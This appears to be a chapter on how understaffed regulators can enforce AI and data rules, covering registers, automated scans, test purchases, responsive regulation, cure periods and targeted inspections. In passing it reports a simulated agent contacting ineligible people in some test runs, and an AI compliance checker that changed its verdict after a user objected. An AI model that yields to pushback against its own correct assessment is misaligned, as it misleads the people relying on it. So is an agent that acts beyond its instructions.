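Requiring firms to register gives a regulator a list of them and a breach that is easy to prove. California requires data brokers, firms that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, to register every year. Those that don't face a fine of $200 a day. In October 2024 the state's privacy agency announced a sweep for unregistered brokers, and within weeks it had settled with two small sales-data firms, Growbots for $35,400 and UpLead for $34,400. The agency had to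 show only that each firm was a data broker and was missing from the register, so it did not have to examine how either firm handled anyone's data.

The weakness of registration is that dishonest firms can choose not to register. One way to find them is to compare registers. In June 2025 two advocacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the data broker registers of the four US states that had one. They found 291 companies that had registered in another state but not in California. This did not prove 291 violations, because the states define data brokers differently and some of the companies may do no business that California covers. It is another case of null compliance, but here the agency has a list of names short enough that it can write to every company. A firm that falls outside the definition can explain why in its reply.

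Registers also depend on accurate self-reporting. Even New York City's list of the algorithmic tools used by its own agencies relies on those agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A café owner who doesn't realise that her booking software contains AI will not register it.

Registration can also take up a lot of honest firms' time. If each of the 37,000 German firms in the earlier estimate spent one hour a year on a registration form, together they would spend more time than the Bundesnetzagentur plans to spend on market surveillance. The AI Act mostly avoids this by making providers register their high-risk systems in an EU database, while the only deployers that must register are public bodies. The furniture shop will not appear in the database, but the supplier of its CV software should, and the supplier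 knows who its customers are.

### Automated scans of websites

A program can check thousands of websites for breaches that are publicly visible. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office did this with cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The law requires consent for advertising cookies. The regulator checked whether a site set these cookies before the visitor made a choice, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site kept tracking people who refused.

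In November 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites about their cookie banners, and 38 had changed them by the end of January 2024. In January 2025 it extended the review to the top 1,000 sites, and it had raised concerns with 134 of the first 200 it assessed. By December 2025 it reported that more than 95 percent of the 1,000 sites passed its tests, and that over half of the 1,000 did so only after it contacted them. Few enforcement programmes reach so many actors with so little litigation, but the ICO had picked sites with a reputation to protect and a breach that a web developer can fix in days.

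A scanner can check only what a website sends to a browser, not what a company does with data afterwards, and it may fail on sites built in an unusual way. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues set out to examine consent pop-ups on the 10,000 most popular British websites. Their program could analyse only the 680 sites that used one of the five main pop-up suppliers, and 11.8 percent of those met the minimum legal requirements that the researchers tested. The analysis left out sites with home-made pop-ups, which may well include many small businesses.

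False alarms become a problem when violations are uncommon. Suppose a program scans 10,000 websites, 500 of which break a rule. If it catches 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it flags 450 violators and 950 compliant sites, so about two in three flags are wrong. Automatically fining all 1,400 sites would be indefensible. But a person who spends ten minutes on each could catch most of the mistakes in about 230 hours, and an initial letter asking for an explanation burdens an innocent site far less than a penalty.

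Automated scans can check for chatbot notices fairly well. A program could open the dental clinic's website, start a chat and save a screenshot showing whether a notice appeared. It could not always tell whether a person or a machine was answering, and the AI Act requires no notice where the use of AI is obvious. Scans can reveal almost nothing about the CV software, because it runs out of public view after the applicant applies.

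### Test purchases and paired tests

Inspectors can learn more than a company's public page shows by acting as customers. The US Federal Trade Commission used to send unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy video games rated for people over 17. The share who succeeded fell from 85 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2013. The ratings were an industry code, not a law, but the method let the Commission measure compliance without relying on complaints or retailers' own accounts.

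To detect discrimination, investigators send matched pairs of testers, because a tester making a single purchase does not know how the seller would have treated someone else. In a 2012 study for the US housing department, pairs of testers, one white and one from a minority group, made more than 8,000 inquiries about homes. The testers in each pair had similar incomes and asked about the same advertisements. Agents told Black renters of about 11 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white renters. Investigators can test hiring software the same way, by submitting two CVs that differ only in a name or a date of birth.

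Such a study's averages are much more reliable than its finding about any one landlord, who may have treated two people differently by chance. AI systems are also hard to judge from a single test because they can give different answers to the same request. In the simulated asset management firm described earlier, the agent with clear instructions still wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. If a system fails at that rate, one test has a 73 percent chance of missing the fault. That chance falls to 21 percent after five tests and below 5 percent after ten.

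Repeating a test also protects innocent actors, because several recorded instances of the same failure are better evidence than one odd reply. But repetition takes time and may reveal the inspection. The owner of a furniture shop would find it strange to receive fifty near-identical CVs for one job. Testers may also need legal authority to invent a person, particularly if the system asks for an identity document. Test purchases work only on actors that the authority has already found.

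### Using AI to read adverts and filings

Older scanners look for fixed signs, such as a cookie with a particular name. Language models can read ordinary text, so regulators can use them to search for claims and practices that no fixed pattern would catch. The UK's industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority has one of the largest systems of this kind, which processed about 28 million online adverts in 2024. Advertisers changed or withdrew some 34,000 adverts that year after the authority stepped in, and more than nine in ten of those cases began with its own monitoring rather than a complaint.

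Software flags adverts that probably break a rule, and staff with specialist knowledge review them. This review is the main safeguard against false positives, but it can't catch violations in the adverts the software doesn't flag, because nobody reads those. The only way to estimate how many violations the software misses is to have people check a random sample of the unflagged adverts. A small agency may be tempted to skip that work because it produces few cases.

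Regulators can use software to search firms' filings for signs of rule-breaking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has used it to look for investment advisers whose written disclosures resemble those of advisers its examiners had referred for enforcement, according to *Government by Algorithm* (David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). Such a tool can only flag firms that have filed something. It can also miss the kinds of misconduct that past examiners missed, because it learns from the cases they found.

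An agency enforcing a law like Local Law 144 could have a model read job adverts and careers pages for signs that an employer uses hiring software, such as a mention of "AI-assisted screening" or a link to a known supplier's application form. Staff would then check which of those employers had published an audit. A missing audit would give the agency a reason to write to a particular employer, though it would not prove that the employer's tool was covered. This screening would also have shortened the work of the Cornell students, who clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing. Only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, so human searchers, like models, can produce many false positives.

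Employers that are open about using AI are the easiest to find by searching careers pages. If the city regularly sent letters to employers whose pages mention AI, some would delete the mention but keep using the software. An agency can reduce that incentive by also writing to a random selection of employers whose pages don't mention AI.

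## Starting with advice and escalating: responsive regulation

When an authority finds a firm that may be breaking an AI rule, it can explain the rule, threaten a fine or impose one. Responsive regulation is a theory about the order of these steps, and its central advice is to begin by talking and punish only firms that do not cooperate. Governments and regulators in many countries apply some version of it, and it appeals to small agencies because a letter costs far less than a court case.

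### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, developed responsive regulation to settle an old dispute. Most academics who studied regulation believed that firms obey only when they fear tough sanctions, while most regulators believed that persuasion works. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that each side was right about some firms some of the time.

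Part of the evidence came from Braithwaite's fieldwork in the drug, coal and nursing home industries, where he interviewed executives and watched inspectors. Nursing home managers often made costly changes even where the authority never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, some said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Other managers spoke warmly of their responsibilities but did nothing.

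Persuasion alone will not stop firms that break rules for profit. But an authority that punishes from the start will offend firms that meant well, and may drive a whole industry to share ways to resist inspectors. Punishment also uses up staff time, because inspectors who prosecute every breach spend their days in court.

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was the enforcement pyramid, a ladder of responses that is widest at the bottom because the authority uses the lowest steps most often. If the dental clinic with the chatbot has no notice telling patients that they are talking to a machine, the ladder could look like this:

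1. Advice. An official explains the rule and suggests a sentence to put at the top of the chat window.
2. Warning. If the notice is still missing a month later, a formal letter sets a deadline and states the possible fine.
3. Fine. For a clinic with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is €30,000.
4. Exclusion. The authority orders the clinic to take the chatbot offline.

The clinic's response determines how far the authority escalates. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, rejected sorting breaches in advance into minor ones that deserve advice and grave ones that deserve prosecution. Even when a nuclear plant flouts its safety rules, he would start with dialogue unless there were compelling reasons not to. Once the clinic adds its notice, the authority returns to advice, because a firm that gets no credit for reforming has little reason to reform.

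The rule for moving up and down comes from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled inspection as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each can gain by exploiting the other's trust. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can help or prosecute. If they meet only once, a firm that cares only about money should evade. If they keep meeting, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first, punishing as soon as the firm evades, and cooperating again as soon as it complies. A firm that keeps evading can then exploit the regulator's trust only once, and a firm that reforms avoids a lasting conflict.

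In simplified form, a firm that has received advice will follow it when

chance of a return check × sanction at that check ≥ gain from carrying on.

If a firm gains €20,000 by breaking the rules and faces a €30,000 sanction, the chance of a return check must be at least two in three to deter it. This resembles Becker's condition for deterrence, except that the probability is the chance that the authority returns to a firm it has already contacted. An official can raise that chance to nearly 100 percent by scheduling the check. Escalation can therefore deter firms the authority has already contacted, using modest resources, but it does nothing about firms the authority has never contacted.

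### Which response suits which firm

Braithwaite matched the main levels of the pyramid to three assumptions about why a firm breaks a rule.

| Assumed actor | Why it breaks the rule | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | It did not know or did not notice | Persuasion | A clinic that has never heard of the duty to disclose a chatbot |
| Calculating | The breach pays | Deterrence | A recruitment agency that saves money by leaving its software unsupervised |
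| Incompetent | It cannot comply, even if it wants to | Exclusion | A shop that still cannot oversee its CV software after help and a fine |

An inspector does not need to know in advance what kind of firm she is facing. She starts by treating every firm as willing to comply and learns more from how it reacts. A firm that ignores advice but obeys after a fine was probably calculating whether compliance was worth it. If dialogue and penalties both fail, Braithwaite thought, it is usually because the managers do not know how to comply, so more fines are pointless and someone else has to take over.

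Starting with dialogue also makes later punishment look fairer. In Braithwaite's example, an inspector lets a breach go but warns the manager that she will have to shut the production line if she finds it again. A manager who has accepted those terms is less likely to feel ambushed by the shutdown, and people are more likely to obey an authority they consider fair.

AI complicates the "incompetent" case, because a deployer may lack knowledge that only its supplier has. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and that customers may never hear of those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when components from different companies are combined, so nobody knows of them beforehand. Microsoft funded the research, though the argument would put more responsibility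 on companies like Microsoft. If the furniture shop cannot explain why its software ranks older applicants lower, banning the shop from using the software protects its own applicants but does not fix the software for the supplier's other customers.

In another respect AI makes exclusion easier. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two legal scholars at the London School of Economics, noted that some sanctions, such as revoking the licence of a major utility, are so drastic that nobody believes the regulator will use them. Ordering a shop to stop using one program is much less drastic. The shop can read the CVs by hand and keep its fifteen workers, so the threat is more believable. This does not help with the person who sells the image app, who would lose the business along with the AI system.

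### Making punishment cheap

For a small agency, the theory's most important claim is that firms can be induced to punish themselves. If a firm believes that the authority will escalate as far as it must, the firm will prefer to accept a milder penalty early on. It may agree to compensate the people it harmed or to pay for a new compliance system, and it organises these things itself. Braithwaite concluded that once most punishment is self-imposed, the state has enough capacity to punish where it needs to.

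The Bundesnetzagentur's planned hours illustrate the possible saving. Suppose a letter, a reply and a follow-up check take 5 hours per firm, and one firm in ten resists and needs a full case of 100 hours. At an average of 15 hours per firm, the agency's 28,480 hours of market surveillance would cover about 1,900 firms a year, or about 5 percent of the 37,000 German firms in the earlier estimate. If every firm got a full case, they would cover only 285. If four firms in ten resisted, the average would rise to 45 hours and the agency would reach about 630. The hours per firm and the shares that resist are guesses, but they show that the saving depends heavily on most firms complying early.

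Firms comply early only if they believe the regulator will use the penalties at the top of the pyramid. The sites that changed their behaviour without paying Ofcom's fines may have taken the threat of blocking more seriously than the fines. The approach can also fail if so many firms defy the authority at once that it cannot punish them all, a problem covered in the later section on concentrating effort.

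Braithwaite recognised that a regulator in a poor country may have no strong sanction to threaten. Drawing on an idea of his colleague Peter Drahos, he proposed that such a regulator escalate by enlisting more partners, a strategy he called networked escalation. The regulator first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in two outside organisations, and if they fail too, it brings in more. These partners may be professional bodies, charities, journalists or agencies of other states. For example, an aviation regulator facing an unsafe airline could enlist the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a health regulator worried about a drug trial could ask the US Food and Drug Administration to audit it. Braithwaite also wanted to reward informers with a share of the penalties, a method covered in the section on private enforcement.

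An AI authority in a small country could do something similar with the clinic. It could ask the dental association to remind members of the rule, then ask the web designers who install chatbots to add the notice by default, and then ask the data protection authority to raise the matter on its own visits. None of this requires a court case. Each partner knows the clinics better than the AI authority does, and a dentist may care more about other dentists' opinions than about a letter from a telecoms regulator.

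But a regulator can only enlist partners that exist and are willing to help. Braithwaite conceded that poor countries, which most need the strategy, have fewer and weaker charities and professional bodies. He also noted that only a few well-connected actors in any network can escalate this way, and that if they all share one aim, nobody may check them. In AI, the professions have strong associations, but nobody represents people who sell image apps from home.

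### What the tests found

Researchers have tested parts of the theory more often than the whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tried to test the full sequence. They used survey responses from 999 large Australian businesses, collected in 2004 and 2005. The firms reported how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had reacted to them and how they had reacted in turn, from the start of an investigation to its end. Nielsen and Parker measured two versions of the theory, tit-for-tat and restorative justice. In restorative justice, the regulator talks respectfully with a firm about the harm the firm did and how to repair it.

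The study found little sign that the regulator was practising tit-for-tat. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, but their attitudes to the law did not improve. Restorative treatment was linked to better attitudes but no clear change in behaviour. One reading is that escalation improves behaviour and dialogue improves attitudes, so a regulator needs both. But the evidence comes from firms' own accounts, and the firms were large. Since tit-for-tat was so rare, the study is better evidence of how hard it is to practise than of how well it works.

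The same survey gives a better picture of what firms think of regulators. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively, and businesses accused him of conducting trial by media. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) divided the firms into those that saw the regulator as a threat, those that saw no threat, and those that found it both strong and fair. The last group, a minority, had better compliance management and better attitudes towards the law. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some influence on management, but Parker and Nielsen thought a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. Well-run firms may also find regulators easier to get on with.

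Evidence on small organisations is scarcer. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing home sector for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* and compared their answers with official compliance records. Executives who thought an inspector would detect a breach were somewhat more likely to comply, but how likely or severe they expected punishment to be made no difference. If that holds for shops and clinics, an authority gains more by showing that it notices breaches than by raising fines. However, the nursing home regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the result does not show that people would ignore harsher ones.

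The most favourable evidence comes from a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) concluded that a mixture of agency interventions probably has the biggest effect, and likened this to responsive regulation. Braithwaite's website lists the review among the evidence that responsive regulation is effective. However, the review supports using several tools more clearly than it supports using them in the order Braithwaite recommends, because an authority that fined first and advised afterwards would also be using a mixture. The review also warned of shortcomings in the literature.

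Regulators with legal powers at every level of the enforcement pyramid may still not escalate through them in order. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, examined how Australia's corporate regulator used civil penalties, which belong in the middle of the pyramid, and found that its practice differed from the theory.

### How inspectors apply the theory

The Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority had adopted responsive regulation as official policy, which made it a good place to test whether inspectors can carry it out. Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, used observation, interviews and a survey to test three assumptions, and found reason to doubt all of them: that inspectors can tell which enforcement style a case calls for, that they can use it, and that they control the side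 effects.

An earlier article on the same agency, *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* (2008), roughly "fish just smells like that", describes visits by 17 inspectors to 106 businesses. The inspectors disagreed about whether most businesses were honest. Eight thought that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, and four thought the opposite. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors judged the same fictional cases and gave 11 different responses to one of them. One inspector would have given the owner two warnings, while another would have imposed more than €2,000 in fines. One team fined in 86 percent of the cases and the other in 26 percent.

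The teams differed outside the training room too. At a summer festival, one team kept issuing fines while the other gave advice, so a stallholder's treatment depended on which side of the field the stall was on. The teams also disagreed about whether Peking duck could safely hang outside a fridge. When an inspector walked in, one Chinese restaurant owner asked him which team he came from.

Inspectors could not always respond to a breach the way they wanted to. Some issued fines that they expected to backfire, because they felt obliged to. Others let a breach pass because they expected the office that processed fines to reject the evidence. Language was the biggest obstacle. The owner of a small Turkish supermarket nodded throughout an explanation of how to store perishable food, and the inspector left satisfied. The next day a researcher found that the owner spoke no Dutch and had changed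 nothing.

Owners also tended to remember the harshest moment of a visit. A snack bar owner chatted happily with the inspector until he was fined for a temperature reading, then ranted against the authority and the legal system. Another owner, who had received mostly explanations and one warning, said the visit had damaged her relationship with the authority, and her family filed a complaint. These cases weaken the idea that a regulator can keep the threat of harsh penalties in the background while treating owners gently.

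Inspectors enforcing AI rules would face some of these problems too. The clinic's duty to disclose its chatbot is the same in every EU country, but each country's officials will decide whether a missing notice deserves a letter or a fine. Some owners may not read the local language well enough to follow written advice, although translation software makes that easier to fix than it was in 2008. A small new team could agree on its approach by judging practice cases together, as the Dutch teams did, and settling the differences before it writes to anyone.

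### What small firms think compliance means

The theory assumes that a willing firm, once advised, will take responsibility for obeying the rule. Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp tested something close to this in *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses*, a 2005 study of British food businesses. The law required owners to identify hazards and control them continuously, but owners tended to think they complied if they had done whatever the inspector told them to at the last visit.

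Owners who think this way readily fix a problem when told how, but are hard to keep alert to new ones. The dental clinic will probably add a notice if an official sends it the exact wording. It may then consider the matter closed, and the notice may disappear when its web designer replaces the chatbot the following spring. If the instruction is "assess the risks of your system", the owner has to work out what to do, probably for the first time. An owner who has received no visit or letter may take that as proof that nothing is wrong.

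### The strongest objections

Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) brings together the main criticisms of responsive regulation, several of which matter for AI. It followed a study of enforcement, done for Britain's environment ministry, that included about fifty interviews with ministry staff.

Escalation needs repeated contact, and some industries offer little of it. Fishing boats, for example, move around, land their catch in many places and rarely meet inspectors. Firms' opinions of a regulator also seem to depend on contact. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues surveyed managers about hypothetical situations and found that fair treatment and the legitimacy of the law mattered only to those who had dealt directly with the regulator. An authority that reaches 5 percent of firms each year can't build that kind of relationship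 with the rest.

Automated checks can supply some of the missing contact. When Britain's data protection regulator wrote to websites about their cookie banners, it could recheck the banners at almost no cost. An AI authority could do the same with chatbot notices and escalate against sites that ignored two letters. It cannot do this with the shop's CV software, which a scanner cannot access.

Motives are also hard to read. Baldwin and Black noted that firms often respond to competitors or industry habits, and hardly at all to the regulator. A clinic that does not answer a letter may be defiant, or the letter may have gone to spam. Starting with advice wastes time if an authority already knows that most people in a market are unwilling to take it. Someone who sells an "undressing" app and hides their name has already shown more about their motive than their response to a friendly letter would,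 so the authority should start with one of its stronger sanctions.

A firm may get confusing messages from several regulators. When Baldwin and Black did their research, the ministry, local councils and the police all had powers over illegally dumped rubbish. The furniture shop could hear from the AI authority, the data protection commissioner and an equality body about the same program. If one advises it to wait and another threatens a fine, the shop learns little about what happens if it cooperates.

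Lawyers also complain that regulators using the pyramid punish firms for their attitude instead of the harm they cause. A polite firm that did great damage may receive advice, while a rude one that did almost none moves towards a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that the aim is to prevent the next breach, and that a firm's cooperation predicts future breaches better than the harm it has already done. That will not satisfy a job applicant whom the software rejected unlawfully, so an authority should keep compensation for victims separate from how gently it treats the firm.

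Baldwin and Black proposed that regulators consider a firm's attitudes and how it operates as well as its cooperation. Regulators should also consider their own institutional setting, how their tools interact, whether the whole regime is working, and how all of these change. This is sensible, but it is a lot of work for 43 people. Baldwin and Black acknowledged the concern that such an analysis might be too demanding for regulators with limited time and money.

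*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds the hypothesis that escalation works only if the regulator can narrow the gap between the law and the moral views of the people it regulates. Most clinic owners would probably accept that patients should know when they are talking to a machine. Fewer may see why they must also keep certain records, and those who don't may see a fine for missing records as harassment.

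### Cure periods and grace periods

Some AI laws include a cure period, a fixed time in which a violator can correct a breach and avoid a penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires the attorney general to notify a violator and wait 60 days before suing. The violator avoids a penalty if it fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its internal policies. If it does not, or if it breaks its written assurance, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach.

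Starting with advice suits an understaffed office in some ways. One letter can end a case, and the firm has to produce the evidence that it has changed, which would otherwise be the most expensive part of the regulator's work. A firm that broke the rules unknowingly loses nothing by admitting it.

But a right to cure removes the risk of a fine for a firm that breaks the rule on purpose. Suppose a duty costs €20,000 a year to obey. A calculating firm can ignore it until the authority sends a letter, comply within 60 days and keep what it saved in earlier years. Raising the fine does not change this, because the firm never expects to pay one. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory allows the authority to skip the first step when it has compelling reasons, but a compulsory cure period removes that option.

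The Texas law makes this problem worse because it mainly forbids intentional misconduct, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Starting with persuasion makes most sense for people who did not realise they were breaking a rule, and few intentional violators are in that position. A better design for a small authority would not give the person with the image app 60 more days. It would give each firm one chance to fix a violation, allow no such chance for banned practices, and let officials refuse it when a firm clearly knew the rule.

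A grace period postpones enforcement against everyone until a set date. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The delay gives small firms time to learn their duties and officials time to write guidance before the first disputes.

In a grace period, unlike a cure period, the regulator does not notify individual firms that they are breaking the law, so an owner who has not heard of the rule will not know that a deadline is approaching. In tit-for-tat terms, the regulator cooperates for a year whatever firms do, so it does not learn which of them are willing to comply. If it sent advice during the year and recorded who responded, then by the time it could issue fines it would have a list of firms that had ignored the advice.

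### Guidance and sandboxes

Guidance is the cheapest form of advice, because an authority writes it once for everybody. But the authority cannot see who has read it, and so cannot escalate against those who ignored it. An owner also has to do more work to apply a document about a whole law than a letter about her own chatbot. The British food study suggests that short instructions with examples, such as wording for a chatbot notice, would work better for small firms than an explanation of principles.

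In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with other countries. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act.

In his later work, Braithwaite added a "pyramid of supports" to the pyramid of sanctions, in which regulators help the leading firms go beyond the current standard and then use them to improve the laggards. Sandboxes also support leading firms, but they take many staff hours per firm and attract firms that already want to comply. Sandboxes help the thousands of other firms only if the authority publishes what it learned in a form that a shop can use. Supervising one provider whose software runs in hundreds of shops is a much better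 use of staff time than supervising one of the shops.

### Online compliance checkers

Many small firms will first get advice from a website that asks them questions and reports which duties apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) found 45 such tools in September 2025 and studied 12 of them. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so it probably advises more people than any national authority could.

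The researchers invented six cases, including recruitment software, an online shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and entered them into the eight tools that worked as questionnaires. This produced 48 reports. They also checked which articles of the Act all 12 tools covered.

The tools were better at naming a risk category than at explaining what to do about it. Ten of the 12 covered the banned practices and the definition of high-risk systems, but only five covered the duties of deployers. Four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user as a provider or a deployer, which determines what the furniture shop has to do. On average, 65 percent of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a user could follow. The European Commission's checker was among the strongest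 overall, yet 83 percent of its sentences were hedged.

Some caution is right, because a questionnaire cannot cover everything about a firm. But the researchers complained that the reports rarely separated doubt about the law from a missing fact that the user could supply. Telling the shop "You are a deployer if you rent this software from someone else" would help it more than saying that it may have obligations.

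Other faults could mislead users. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places, so a private firm had to give an inaccurate answer to continue. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or contradicted each other. A chatbot-based checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on one model, then correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In another conversation, it changed its verdict after the user objected. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but users can still argue their way to the answer they want if the checker gives way to objections.

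The tools may have improved since the researchers inspected them, but any that still use the old timetable now give the wrong date for the high-risk duties. The larger worry is that owners may rely too heavily on the results. If small food businesses believed that compliance meant doing what the inspector said, an owner who never meets an inspector may think it means doing what the website said. A tool's report that names a risk category but omits her duties could make her more confident without making her more compliant.

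Tao and colleagues recommended that checkers record the user's answers, the assumptions and the reasoning in a report that the user can save. These reports would help authorities judge a firm's motives. If the furniture shop answered honestly and the checker overlooked a duty, an official can correct the mistake with advice. If the shop said that a person reviewed every ranking when nobody did, the official has a reason to skip a step of escalation. But firms may stop using checkers if they expect an authority to hold their answers against them. An authority could avoid this by asking for a saved report only when a firm relies on the checker as an excuse.

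## Choosing whom to inspect

Advice, warnings and fines work best on firms that an authority has already contacted, and a small authority can contact few. By the rough German figures used earlier, the Bundesnetzagentur could complete about 285 full cases a year among 37,000 firms. It can pick those firms at random or use targeting, which means choosing them by past record or predicted risk. Economists have worked out how much targeting can achieve in theory, and several regulators have let researchers test it on real firms.

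### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. His model divides firms into an ordinary group and a watched group. The agency inspects watched firms more often and fines them more heavily. An ordinary firm caught breaking the rule moves to the watched group, and a watched firm that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

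Suppose that obeying a rule costs a firm 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 15. The agency fines only watched firms. When it catches an ordinary firm breaking the rule, it moves the firm to the watched group without a fine. Each year it inspects 5 percent of ordinary firms and 50 percent of watched ones, and it returns one in five of the watched firms it finds compliant to the ordinary group. Firms care only about money, and they value a cost due next year at 90 percent of the same cost today (a discount factor of 0.9).

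An ordinary firm will break the rule, because obeying would cost it 10 a year and would only avoid a one-in-twenty chance of joining the watched group, an expected loss of about 1.9.

A watched firm that breaks the rule expects a fine of 7.5 a year, which is still less than 10. By the ordinary deterrence condition it should carry on. But only compliant firms can leave the group. Let W be everything a firm will pay, in today's money, if it starts out watched and obeys whenever it is in that group. Let O be the same total for a firm that starts out ordinary. Then

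W = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9W + 0.1O)

O = 0.9 × (0.95O + 0.05W)

The 0.1 in the first line is the chance of an inspection (0.5) times the chance of release after passing it (0.2). The solution is W ≈ 61.7 and O ≈ 19.1. A watched firm that never obeys stays watched forever and pays 7.5 a year, for a total of 75. Obeying costs less (W ≈ 61.7), so watched firms comply.

On average, a firm spends 20 years in the ordinary group before an inspector catches it, then 10 years in the watched group before it is released. So about a third of firms are watched at any time, and these are the ones that comply. The average inspection rate is 20 percent. If the agency inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would be 3 and nobody would comply.

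Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage". It comes from the prospect of release from the watched group, which costs the agency nothing. Oddly, the firms with clean records are the ones breaking the rule, and they do so all the time. The watched third of firms also receives five-sixths of the inspections. A firm whose compliance costs exceed about 12.2 a year would keep violating even while watched.

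### Random entry and a laboratory test

In Harrington's scheme, inspections of ordinary firms serve only to move some of them into the watched group. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) proposed moving some firms into that group at random instead, without inspecting any ordinary firms. The agency releases a watched firm as soon as it passes one inspection. Watched firms still have the same reason to obey, since passing an inspection is the only way to leave the group.

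The table applies both rules to the example above.

| Rule | Ordinary firms inspected | Watched firms inspected | Average inspection rate | Firms complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even inspection | 20 percent | no such group | 20 percent | None |
| Harrington's two groups | 5 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent | One third |
| Friesen's random entry | None | 31 percent | 10 percent | One third |

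Harrington's rule could also work with fewer inspections if the agency adjusted the rule's settings, but it would still need an average inspection rate of about 17 percent. Under Friesen's rule, even inspecting every firm in the watched group may not be enough when obeying is expensive compared with the maximum fine, or when the agency wants most firms to comply. Neither rule helps if the agency wants full compliance, because the expected penalty in the ordinary group would then have to exceed the cost of obeying.

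Both models assume that firms calculate well. To test whether people behave as predicted, Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 Purdue University students play firms for money. In the ordinary group, a computer inspected 20 percent of players and the fine was 50. In the watched group, it inspected 50 percent and the fine was 300, so a violator there faced an expected fine of 150. Each student chose 61 times whether to comply, under several combinations of compliance cost and chance of release from the watched group.

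The crucial test was a compliance cost of 200, which is more than 150. With a 90 percent chance of release after a passed inspection, the model predicts that every watched player will comply, and 63 percent of choices were compliant. With a 10 percent chance, it predicts that none will, but 51 percent of choices were compliant. Players responded in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than the model predicts. Ordinary players facing the same cost and a 90 percent chance of release broke the rule 89 percent of the time, close to the model's prediction.

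A better chance of release reduced violations among watched players at every cost level. At the highest cost, where the model predicts that no one will comply, the violation rate fell from 81 to 64 percent. Although the players were students playing for about $13, a small agency can still learn from this that firms should know exactly how to get off the watch list and should be able to do so quickly.

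Economists disagree about whether leverage explains how firms actually behave. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results need not hold when firms differ and the agency does not know their costs. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found no real puzzle in Norwegian data, because minor violations were common and rarely punished, while serious ones were rarer and carried a credible penalty. *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offered another explanation, that an agency overlooks some breaches in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere. These objections concern why firms comply and leave open whether an agency would gain by adopting Harrington's rule.

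### Targeting by past record

US air pollution enforcement uses something close to the two groups. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners label repeat or serious offenders "high priority violators" and subject them to more inspections and higher fines. One Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it had a smaller release in 2012, similar to earlier ones at the plant, the fine was twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The regulator removed the label in 2013, after the refinery had paid for two sets of improvements.

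Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the value of this escalation with a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment. They fitted it to records of nearly all US plants in heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. In their simulations, if fines did not depend on a plant's record, the same total fines would result in 164 percent more pollution damage. To keep the damage constant, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 percent.

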